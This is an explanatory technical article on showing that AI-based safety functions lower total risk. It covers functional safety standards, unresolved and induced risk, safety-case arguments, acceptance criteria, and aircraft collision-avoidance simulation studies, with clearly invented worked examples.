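# Showing that an AI safety function lowers overall risk

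## What a safety function is and how an AI one can add risk

A safety function is something a machine or control system does to reach or keep a safe state when a specific dangerous event threatens. For example, a brake grips a lift when its cable goes slack, and a valve shuts off the gas when a flame goes out. Engineers have long built such functions from switches, relays and simple programs. They now also use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data. A car may brake for a pedestrian that a neural network has detected in a camera image, or hospital software may warn a nurse that a patient is deteriorating. Any of these functions can also fail to act, act for no reason, or change how the people around it behave, so evidence is needed to show whether it lowers total risk. The vocabulary for discussing this comes mostly from functional safety, an engineering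 discipline older than AI protection.

### The basic terms

The base standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for electrical, electronic and programmable protection in any industry. It defines a safety function as one that has to "achieve or maintain a safe state" of some equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the example of an emergency stop, the red button on a factory machine. The hazardous event is a moving part about to crush someone, the safe state is a machine at standstill, and the function is to stop the drive when somebody presses the button. A safety function protects only against the event it was designed for, so the same button does nothing about an electrical fire or a chemical leak.

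A demand is an occasion on which the function is needed. If a worker presses the button and the machine keeps running, that is a failure on demand. If the machine stops when nobody has pressed the button and there is no danger, for example because a wire has come loose, that is a false activation. Both count as failures under IEC 61508, which says a unit fails when it loses the ability to perform its required function or operates in any way other than as required. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, distinguishes the two by asking whether the system does not perform on demand or performs without a demand.

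Some of the field's terms make false activation sound harmless. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, part of a drilling industry glossary, attributes the false trip of a whole safety system to "safe" failures of its components. That is mostly fair for a machine whose safe state is standing still, although Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008), list equipment stress and hazards during the restart among the effects, along with lost production. Guarding against a failure to act can also make false activation more likely. In *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016), Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen point out that designers usually make a system shut the process down when a component or the power supply fails, which leaves it prone to shutting down when nothing is wrong. A car on a motorway or an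 aircraft in flight has no such safe standstill. If a car brakes fully for a shadow with a lorry close behind, the braking is itself a hazardous event.

### What machine learning changes

In January 2024, the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions known to engineers as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards has an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of the report covers what goes wrong when engineers apply the older methods to learned software.

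The problems start with the specification. For a conventional safety function, engineers list the hazards, write a requirement for each one, and test each requirement separately. A learned function has training data in place of that list, so there is no individual requirement to check a given behaviour against. Testers also cannot isolate one protection from another. Suppose a developer adds images of people in wheelchairs because the detector kept missing them. Training on those images changes the same internal parameters that handle cyclists, so it may also change how well the detector recognises cyclists, and only new tests on both groups would show this. TR 5469 also warns that "What is not in the data cannot be learned."

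Software failures depend on the input. A worn relay fails more or less at random, whatever is happening around it, so a single failure rate describes it well. A software bug is in the program from the start and, according to the IADC Lexicon, causes a failure when particular input data activate it. This is true of both ordinary code and neural networks, but the inputs that cause failures are harder to find in a neural network. The structure of an ordinary program roughly follows the structure of the problem, so testers can work through the two together. Most data-driven models have no such correspondence, which makes many established test techniques inefficient or useless on them.

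Every percentage quoted later depends on the mix of demands the system faces. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 90% of people by day and 50% by night. If three quarters of the demands come by day, it catches 80% overall. At a site where half the demands come at night, the same software catches 70%.

Performance can shift within one site as well. TR 5469 separates data drift, where the inputs in service stop resembling the training data, from concept drift, where the right answer to a given input changes. A new season, different lighting or a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage can produce data drift. For concept drift the example is a model that judges, from a distance sensor, how near a worker may come to a machine. Somebody raises the machine's speed, the sensor readings look as they always did, and the distance that used to be safe no longer is. (A fixed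 distance limit would be wrong too in that case. But an engineer can look a fixed limit up and change it, which is a good deal harder with a judgement spread over a network's parameters.)

### Where the AI stands

How much these weaknesses matter depends on where the AI sits in relation to the rest of the protection.

The least risky arrangement adds AI to existing protection that stays in place. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4% in air upwards, and a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when a leak reaches that limit. Shutdowns are costly, and the existing sensors show only the present concentration. The new system adds a forecast so that operators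 can act before the shutdown trips. A set of neural networks estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings, and a statistical model predicts, with confidence bounds, how the gas cloud will spread over the next moments. On recorded hydrogen releases in a test channel rather than a ship's compartment, the leak-rate estimates were off by 0.052 grams per second on average. If the forecast fails, the shutdown still trips, and the crew are no worse off than without AI, provided they have not got used to waiting for the forecast.

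The standard is harsher when an AI replaces an existing device or person, as when a camera system takes over from the light barrier in front of a press, or a driverless car takes over from a driver. The AI must now prevent whatever harm its predecessor prevented, so it should be compared with its predecessor's record. If the AI fails to stop an accident that the light barrier would have stopped, it has added that accident, even if it also stops many that the barrier would have missed.

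AI can also run the equipment while conventional protection, built without machine learning, guards it. For example, a learned controller sets the temperature of a reactor, and a fixed limit cuts the heating if the temperature climbs too far. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their slides, Lundteigen and Rausand show protection as a series of layers, from the process design through ordinary control and alarms to relief valves and emergency response, and assume that each layer is independent of the others. In the reactor example, the AI controller is not a safety function, but it still affects total risk because it determines how often the protection has to act. Suppose the protection fails once in a thousand demands. With one demand a year, a dangerous event gets through about once in a thousand years, but with one a day, it happens about every three years.

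### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

The classification in TR 5469 has two axes. The usage level records what part the AI plays in the safety function.

| Usage level | Part that the AI plays |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the system without making automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Serves only as a tool during development, for a function that can decide automatically |
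| B2 | Serves only as a tool during development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and, through segregation, has no effect on it |

An AI that replaces a protective device and triggers the stop itself falls under A1. AI that is added on top of existing protection, or that controls guarded equipment, will usually fall under C or D.

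The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely with existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear rule with hand-set parameters. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods gives enough assurance. One product can mix classes. For example, the code libraries beneath a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III. At Levels A to C, Class II needs additional requirements, and there is no accepted way to assure Class III. At Level D, existing risk-reduction methods suffice for all three classes.

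The distinction between Levels C and D therefore matters a lot, and the hydrogen forecast shows how easily people could dispute it. Flehmig and colleagues place their system at Level D because the emergency shutdown runs on separate conventional logic that the AI cannot alter. But TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the forecast is meant to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns. Level D looks right given the wiring, but Level C looks closer given the forecast's effect, since a forecast that wrongly reassured operators could leave more leaks for the shutdown to handle. The levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function, and an AI that is well separated from it can still change how many people get hurt.

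A technical report gives advice but sets no requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the requirements are to come in a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing. Progress has been slow. ISO/IEC registered part 1, the requirements, as a new project on 6 May 2024, and closed comments on a committee draft of part 3, the application examples, on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard on the subject existed.

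The delay matters in practice because IEC 61508 is itself under revision. The draft third edition of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), is to replace the 2010 edition and clarifies the scope on AI. In the draft BSI released for comment, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II only together with TS 22440. For Class III, the draft provides a way to rate the hardware but not the learned software running on it. IEC registered the final text of the new part 2, which covers hardware and systems, on 29 May 2026, and a catalogue entry lists 13 November as the close of IEC voting on it. The base standard may well be published before TS 22440, which it depends on for Class II.

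### Adding up the harm

None of these levels and classes settles whether people end up safer. That takes a comparison with the baseline, the risk that would exist without the AI function. Some harm would have happened anyway and the function fails to prevent it; this is the unresolved risk. Other harm would not have happened without the function, and this is the induced risk. Then:

risk with the function = unresolved risk + induced risk

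risk ratio = (unresolved risk + induced risk) ÷ baseline

A ratio below 1 means that total risk falls. Whether it falls enough to accept the system is a question for the safety case. Functional safety defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so both terms in the sum must use the same scale. The example below treats all injuries as equally severe, which is seldom possible in real cases.

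In an invented example, a company fits its forklift trucks with an AI function that stops the truck when a person is in its path. Without the function, the trucks injure 10 people per million operating hours. The function prevents 80% of those injuries, leaving 2. It also stops the truck 50 times per million hours when nobody is in its path. In 2% of those stops, a load slides off or the driver is thrown forward and somebody gets hurt, which adds 1 injury. Overall, risk falls from 10 injuries per million hours to 3, a ratio of 0.3.

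In a warehouse that keeps people and vehicles well apart, the same trucks might have a baseline of only 0.5 injuries per million hours. The function would still prevent 80% of these, leaving 0.1, but its false stops would still add 1. Installing it would therefore more than double the injury rate, from 0.5 to 1.1 per million hours.

| Invented case (injuries per million hours) | Baseline | Unresolved | Induced | Total | Risk ratio |
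|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy warehouse | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Well-separated warehouse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Busy warehouse, operators relax | 10 | 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.34 |

The number of injuries the function prevents is proportional to the baseline injury rate, but the number of false activations depends on how many hours the trucks run and how many shadows and pallets look like people. For this function, the ratio equals 0.2 plus 1 divided by the baseline, so the function breaks even at a baseline of 1.25 injuries per million hours and does net harm at any safer site. If the busy warehouse paints walkways and trains its drivers until its baseline falls below 1.25, the function will start to cause more injuries than it prevents, even though its software hasn't changed.

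The best setting of the function also depends on the baseline. Suppose the developer makes the detector less sensitive, so that it prevents 70% of injuries and halves the false stops to 25. In the busy warehouse, the total rises from 3 to 3.5. In the well-separated one, it falls from 1.1 to 0.65, though that is still worse than having no function. A developer who tunes the detector on data full of near-collisions will probably pick the setting that suits the busy site.

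The example has so far assumed that people behave as they did before the function was added, but they may not. Drivers who know that the truck will stop by itself may look round less often, and pedestrians may step out more freely. If demands rise by 20% as a result, there will be 12 would-be injuries per million hours instead of 10. The function still fails to prevent a fifth of them, which leaves 2.4 injuries, and the 1 from false stops brings the total to 3.4. The extra 0.4 counts as induced risk because those people would not have been in danger without the function, even though each such accident looks like an ordinary failure on demand when it happens.

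People can add risk even when the AI works correctly. In an example from TR 5469, an automated car slows down on black ice, and the driver, who hasn't noticed the ice and doesn't understand why the car is slowing, takes over. Any resulting crash would also fall under induced risk.

A risk calculation can easily miss this kind of behaviour. An evaluator who studies the forklifts only after installation will count 12 would-be injuries and 3.4 actual ones, a ratio of 0.28. That looks better than 0.3, even though injuries have risen from 3 to 3.4. The correct divisor is still 10, the number of injuries that would have occurred if nobody had installed the function and nobody had relaxed.

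## How a safety case argues that risk falls

The forklift calculations above assumed that every number was known. In practice, somebody has to argue for each number, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

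### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck's stop function prevents at least 70% of injuries". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, for example test results or accident records. The argument explains why the evidence makes the claim true.

Safety cases often omit the argument linking evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI models that places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. For the forklifts, an author might take a test report showing that the detector found 97% of the people in a set of warehouse photographs and place it directly under the claim "prevents at least 70% of injuries". Because the report measures detection in photographs rather than injuries, the safety case still needs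 an argument that the photographs resemble the truck's camera images on a night shift, and that the detector finds people early enough for a loaded truck to stop.

An assumption is something the argument depends on but does not prove, such as that the trucks have a top speed of 10 km/h. Authors write assumptions down so that a site manager who later buys faster trucks can see that the argument no longer covers them.

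### An argument tree for lower total risk

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the claims that support it on branches below. Here is a short one for the forklift function, again with invented numbers:

- Top claim: in indoor warehouses where people and trucks share the floor, the stop function lowers the total injury rate.
  - Baseline: without the function, trucks at these sites would injure at least 8 people per million operating hours. The evidence is injury records from similar sites. The assumption is that those sites report their injuries.
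  - Harm prevented: the function prevents at least 70% of the injuries that would otherwise happen. The evidence is track tests and simulation. The assumption is that the tests contain the same mix of demands as the warehouses.
  - Induced harm: false stops injure at most 2 people per million hours. The evidence is a count of false stops in trial use and tests of what a sudden stop does to loads and drivers. The assumption is that drivers in the tests react as drivers at work do.
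  - Human adaptation: demands rise by no more than 30% once people get used to the function. The evidence is a trial that lasts long enough for habits to change.
  - Monitoring after release: the maker will notice if any of these claims stops being true, and will act on it.

Each number is a cautious limit, whereas the earlier example used best estimates and gave a risk ratio of 0.34. With the cautious limits, adaptation raises the 8 would-be injuries to 10.4, the function fails to prevent 3.12 of them, and false stops add 2. The total is 5.12 against a baseline of 8, a ratio of 0.64. The top claim therefore holds even if all four limits are only just met.

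The baseline injury rate needs a lower limit because the function does net harm at sites that are already safe enough. With the other three limits unchanged, the function breaks even at a baseline of about 3.3 injuries per million hours.

If each of the four limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To be 95% sure of the top claim this way, the author needs to be 98.75% sure of each limit, which takes much more data.

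Monitoring checks that the other four claims remain true once the trucks are in use, but it is not part of the sum. Injuries are too rare to show quickly that something has changed. At the cautious limits, a fleet of 250 trucks that together run a million hours a year would see about five injuries a year. False stops are more useful to monitor because they happen more often. If 2% of them hurt somebody, the limit of 2 injuries a year from false stops corresponds to 100 false stops a year, or about two a week. The safety case can set that figure in advance and require the maker to reopen the argument if the count exceeds it.

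### Four ways to decide what is acceptable

Engineers use several criteria to decide whether a system is acceptable, and the criteria can disagree about the same machine.

The ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires developers to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. What counts as practicable changes with the technology, so a system that met ALARP five years ago may not meet it today. The rule applies only to risks between two limits. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable whatever the developers have done to reduce it, and a risk below the lower limit requires no further spending.

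GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. This works well for a new train on an old line but badly for much of AI. Developers often use AI for tasks that no earlier machine could do, so there is no existing system to compare it with.

Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a technical system must not noticeably raise the death rate that people already face. Most existing functional safety standards follow this principle, which leads to permitted failure rates so low that an AI component may be unable to reach them.

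Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less harm overall than whatever it replaces, usually a human driver. People make many mistakes, so this target is often easier to meet than one based on minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).

The busy warehouse, where the function cuts injuries from 10 to 3 per million hours, shows how the four can come apart:

| Criterion | What the system has to match | Verdict on the forklift function |
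|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | The harm without it | Passes, since 3 is below 10 |
| GAMAB | Comparable systems already in use | Fails if a laser-based stop on the market leaves only 2 |
| MEM | A fixed ceiling tied to the existing death rate | Depends on the ceiling; the old total of 10 is irrelevant |
| ALARP | What further effort could achieve at reasonable cost | Fails while a cheap second camera would prevent another injury |

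### Where positive risk balance comes from

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an expert commission to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), concluded that licensing an automated system was not justifiable unless it promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks.

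Three years later ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated vehicles, made positive risk balance an engineering term. A note to the definition adds the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do. This differs slightly from the commission's test, which was about harm. A fleet that caused half as many crashes as drivers do could still do more harm if its crashes were deadlier.

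The comparison also depends on which driver the system has to be safer than. Crash statistics pool all drivers, including inattentive and inexperienced ones. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, instead refers to a competent and careful driver. A system could easily be safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent and careful one.

Simon Burton of Bosch doubted that an average could carry a safety case alone. Writing in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), he described an automated car that is more likely than a human driver to misclassify road workers and hit them. Most kilometres of motorway have no road workers on them, so the car's total could still look good. Burton expected that neither a court nor the public would put up with it, and argued that engineers have a duty to remove risks that a more rigorous development process would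 have avoided. (The legal and ethical side of this dispute has a section of its own later.)

Burton's solution was to make the top claim a description of safe driving and use statistics to support it. The car should anticipate hazards, obey the law, and prevent or soften collisions that others cause. This claim would cover the case of the road workers, but it can't replace a claim about total risk. A car might follow the rules and still get hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, because drivers behind it don't expect it to brake so early.

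### A numerical target and ALARP side by side

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany put both kinds of criterion into one safety case. Their 2022 paper, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, builds on a structure that the team proposed in 2021. The top claim, that the AI component is sufficiently safe, splits into two branches. One argues that the component meets a numerical target, with a stated level of confidence. The other argues that the developers have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

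The team's 2021 example was a warehouse robot that carries goods among people. Older driverless vehicles do without AI in their safety functions, but they detect little about their surroundings, which limits where they can work. A human forklift driver notices how fast people are walking, whether they have made eye contact, and whether a hand gesture means "after you". To be as flexible, the robot needs AI that detects whether a person has seen it and is giving way. The dangerous error is to detect that signal when nobody has given it, because the robot then keeps going. The target therefore takes the form "no more than one false signal in N cases".

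The proposal leaves N open because it depends on the function and where it is used. As an invented example, suppose forklift drivers injure 10 people per million hours, and a robot doing the same work meets somebody who is *not* giving way 100,000 times in those hours. If one misreading in 20 causes an injury, because most people jump clear, then 200 misreadings cause 10 injuries. To do no more harm than the drivers, the robot can misread at most one in 500 of these people. If people jump clear less often and one misreading in 10 causes an injury, N has to rise to 1,000. Injuries from the robot's unnecessary stops would also count towards the 10, which pushes N up further. The target therefore depends mostly on knowledge about warehouses and the people in them, which testing the AI can't supply.

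Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would not be enough without a numerical limit on risk. In the paper's example, a state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser gets one stop sign in 200 wrong. Its developers may have done everything they reasonably could, but a car that passes four stop signs a day would still misread one about every seven weeks. That is unacceptable at a junction, however much effort went into development.

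The numerical target would also not be enough without ALARP. AI methods improve quickly, and a developer who had already met the target would have no reason to adopt a better one. Some targets are also too easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning about a small risk that people have always accepted. Even a warning that often fails to trigger is better than none, so the target would be lax, and a developer could meet it with a needlessly poor product.

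The two branches draw on different stages of development, although specification and operation support both. Building the model and analysing its weaknesses support only the ALARP branch. Developers might keep searching for better settings as long as the model improves appreciably, and record the point where the gains level off. The final test supports only the target branch. It needs data that the developers have not used before, and they must not use the results to improve the model, since the data would then no longer be a fair check.

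The ALARP branch is harder to check. Developers can measure neuron coverage, for example, the share of a network's units that a set of tests has activated. But nobody has evidence for how much coverage is enough, so an assessor has little basis for judging a team's decision to stop at 90%. The Fraunhofer team concedes that critics could attack both branches for lacking practical experience, and proposes to strengthen them with operational data.

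### Adding evidence from operation

A test result describes the test. Kläs and colleagues work out how much it is worth once the system is on the road, using invented figures for a stop-sign recogniser in Germany. The target is that no more than 2 in 1,000 stop signs go unseen without a warning, and the team wants to be 99.99% sure of it. In a test on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149. (Exactly 2 in 1,000 would be 200, and the difference is the margin for luck.)

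That would settle it if the test pictures were perfect and the car never left the conditions they represent. Neither is realistic. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so the calculation treats every such case as a failure. On the other side of the ledger, a monitor in the car can flag doubtful results so that the car slows down or asks the driver to take over. Together:

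failure probability ≤ t × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper limit that the test places on the failure rate, o is the share of use that falls outside the intended conditions, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and g is the share of use outside the intended conditions that the car detects.

In the example, o is 0.0005. The monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures in a trial, which supports a cautious value of 0.30 for d. Half of the outside use happens abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99% of that, so g is 0.495. If one picture in 1,000 has the wrong label, the calculation must also count each one as hiding a real failure.

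| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted t, perfect labels | Highest permitted t, 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With the test result alone, one wrong label in 1,000 cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64. Checking labels may therefore be the easiest way to strengthen the argument.

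Kläs and colleagues give credit for satellite positioning because its effect can be estimated from data. They also recommend software that flags unfamiliar images, but give it no credit because measuring how much it catches would require a representative sample of such images.

The weakest number is o, because it comes largely from expert judgement, and a 99.99% confidence level on the test does not improve that judgement. If the true value were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, outside use alone would use up the target before accounting for satellite positioning, and no test result could make up for that.

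A larger limitation is that the test measures only missed signs, not false activations, so every picture in it contains a stop sign. A recogniser that reported a stop sign in every picture would get a perfect score, and a monitor that flagged every picture would catch 100% of failures. Either would make the car constantly brake or call for the driver. The calculation therefore supports the branch of the argument tree on harm prevented, but the branch on induced harm needs a separate target, such as a maximum number of needless stops per 1,000 km, and a separate test on roads without stop signs.

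### A procedure borrowed from medicine

Engineers at BMW have tried to weigh the harm a system prevents against the harm it adds. They compared frameworks from railways, aviation and other fields, and chose one from medicine called PrOACT-URL, which came out of a project funded by the European Medicines Agency. Like a vehicle regulator, a drug regulator has to decide on limited data, and some side effects are so rare that they appear only when many people take the drug.

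The letters stand for problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. In BMW's version, the manufacturer first describes the driving function, its operating domain and the crashes it could affect. The objectives are for the system to be safer than a human driver and to avoid more risk than it causes. The alternative is traffic without the system. The manufacturer then estimates the consequences of each option, weighs the good effects against the bad, and reports how uncertain every step is. In the last two steps, the authority decides how much risk to tolerate and whether its decision fits earlier ones and sets a precedent. BMW also added a loop that updates the weighing of good and bad effects with what happens on the road after release.

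Much of the work goes into setting the baseline. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal collisions involving a passenger car ranged from 591 to 782 million km, depending on the year. Two companies that built the same system but took their baselines from different years could set targets that differ by about a third. BMW proposes averaging five years, setting the target two standard deviations above the average, and adding a further margin for whatever the engineers do not know.

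BMW's baseline also includes crashes outside the system's operating domain if the system would have prevented them. For example, if the system drives at up to 130 km/h, BMW still counts a crash at 180 km/h, because a car under the system's control would not have been going that fast. Leaving such crashes out would make the baseline too low and hide a real benefit.

BMW demonstrated the method by simulating a motorway system of this kind. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car brakes gently to a standstill in its lane. Crashes fell by 31.8% when each type of conflict was weighted by how often it appears in national accident statistics. When another car cut in, for example, the collision risk was 57.3% lower than with a human driver. But cut-ins became more frequent, perhaps because the system keeps a larger gap and other drivers move into it. The collision risk also rose in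 some situations, including when the car stopped in its lane and nobody took over.

Accident statistics record what goes wrong with human drivers, so they give no estimate of how often an automated car will stop in a motorway lane. That frequency has to come from data on the system itself. BMW's example had only the expectation that good engineering would keep such stops very rare, so the 31.8% rests on stronger evidence about the harm prevented than about the harm added.

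### Baselines in recent templates

Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose AI have also started to write safety cases, but a baseline is harder for them to find. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. They found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" some baseline without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe, or how large a difference would count as worse. At most about 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

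The templates that Lee and colleagues propose require the author to name the comparator and any threshold, and to list the events that make a fresh check necessary. They try one out on government tenders in a pilot. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaces one of them with the language model GPT-4o. The comparison is between two people and a person working with the AI, and not between the AI and a person. This is the right unit for a claim about total risk, and it fits the whole-system approach that Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, recommend. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.)

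On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. The template makes this comparison explicit, so its weakness is easy to see. If the rates count tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. The acceptance threshold is 5%, and if that means a difference of up to 5 percentage points, the mixed pairs could be inconsistent on nearly 8% of tenders and still count as no worse. Consistency is also only a stand-in for quality. Tenders have no agreed right answer, but a person and an AI can still agree on a bad supplier.

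Another of the templates deals with updates. The safety case's author argues that the new version is no worse than the previous one, that a formal procedure controlled the change, and that safety indicators in operation remain within limits set beforehand. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can let risk accumulate. If every update may be up to 2% riskier than the last and still pass, ten updates can add up to 22% more risk without failing a check. The author can avoid this by also comparing every version with the original baseline, the risk without the AI.

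### The danger of looking only for support

People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued along these lines that safety cases would harm researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Safety engineers have long known this problem as "paper safety", in which a document rubber-stamps a decision already made.

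Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly. They argue that developers should start a safety case at the design stage, base it on the risk assessment, and collect evidence about hazards throughout development. In much recent work on advanced AI, they say, developers produce the argument only when the system is about to be released. Starting early helps because hazards are easier to fix at the design stage. It does less to address the author's motives, since an author can collect one-sided evidence from the first day.

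A more direct remedy is to record objections inside the argument. Each one goes next to the claim it threatens, and the claim counts as unsupported until somebody answers the objection with evidence or weakens the claim. For example, a reviewer might object to the claim that false stops cause at most 2 injuries per million hours, because the test drivers knew the truck could stop suddenly and had braced themselves. The maker can repeat the test with drivers who don't know, or accept a higher limit. Readers can use the tree to see how a higher limit affects the top claim. The claim still holds with a limit of 4, which raises the risk ratio from 0.64 to 0.89, but it fails with a limit of 5, which raises the ratio to just above 1.

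Some researchers on advanced AI would go further and have regulators review a separate "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Keeping the objections in the safety case lets readers find each one beside the claim it concerns, but an author who controls the document can leave out the most damaging objections. This approach therefore works only if someone with no stake in the release has the right to add objections and to decide when an answer is good enough.

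## Simulation with and without the function: aircraft collision avoidance

The argument tree for the forklifts needed a limit on the injuries that false stops would cause. Evidence for such a limit is hard to get before release, because there are no injuries to count yet. Aviation engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s for the system that keeps airliners from colliding in mid-air, which is probably the longest-studied case of measuring induced risk.

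The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it is not AI. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) describes these rules. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate the time until closest approach. When that time drops below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, TCAS displays and announces an instruction to the pilot, such as to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, and if both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The United States has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. The international term for systems of this type is ACAS.

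Air traffic control still has the job of keeping aircraft apart. The baseline is therefore the collision risk in the same airspace, with the same controllers, if no aircraft carried TCAS.

### Running every encounter twice

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to judge a system by comparing the number before and after its introduction, so they simulate them. *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe* (Arino, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) sets out the method in detail.

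The study started with radar recordings from France and south-east England that covered about a million flight hours. These yielded 2,387 encounters in which two aircraft came close enough to trigger an advisory and the horizontal gap between them was so small that only luck had kept it above zero.

Next they counted the features of these encounters, such as the altitude, whether each aircraft was climbing, level or descending, and the vertical distance between them. They turned the counts into tables of probabilities, which form an encounter model when combined with rules for building flight paths. A computer can draw from the tables at random to generate as many new encounters as the engineers want, with roughly the same mix as the real ones.

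The computer then runs each encounter twice. In one run, both aircraft fly on as they would have without TCAS. In the other, TCAS receives simulated measurements and issues an advisory, and a simulated pilot follows it. The standard pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches the vertical speed given in the advisory. Everything else is the same in both runs, so any difference between them is due to TCAS.

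Finally, the engineers add altimeter errors and count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They usually assume that one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

| Run without TCAS | Run with TCAS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | Safe | Resolved |
| Near-collision | Near-collision | Unresolved |
| Safe | Near-collision | Induced |
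| Safe | Safe | No effect on the ratio |

These counts give both parts of the risk ratio. Investigators can't divide real accidents this way, because nobody can repeat the same flight without TCAS. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, notes that after a real collision it would be very difficult to tell whether the system had caused the accident or failed to prevent it.

The simulation tests only the rules inside TCAS and assumes ideal pilots. To assess the whole system, Arino and colleagues fed the results into a diagram of 535 logic gates, which combines them with the probabilities that TCAS tracks the other aircraft, that the pilot sees that aircraft, that a controller intervenes, and that the pilot ignores the advisory. Many of these probabilities are judgements, and the team warned that the answer is "no better than the ability to judge".

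### The main estimates

In 1993 a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) estimated that out of 100 critical encounters, TCAS would resolve 93, leave 7 unresolved and induce 4 new ones. The 11 remaining encounters give a risk ratio of 0.11, and TCAS itself would cause more than a third of them. Carpenter cautions that these figures were a compromise between estimates for different airspaces. They also depend on the assumptions that pilots followed every advisory accurately and that only one of the two aircraft had TCAS.

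The European study of 2002 was less optimistic:

| Estimate | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 panel, one aircraft equipped, ideal pilots | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2002, one aircraft equipped, ideal pilots | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.229 |
| 2002, both aircraft equipped, ideal pilots | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 2002, whole European airspace, realistic pilots | 0.254 | 0.045 | 0.299 |

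In the last row, the one that matters to passengers, TCAS was on about 63% of aircraft. Collision risk in European airspace fell to 0.299 of what it would have been without TCAS, and induced collisions made up 0.045 of that.

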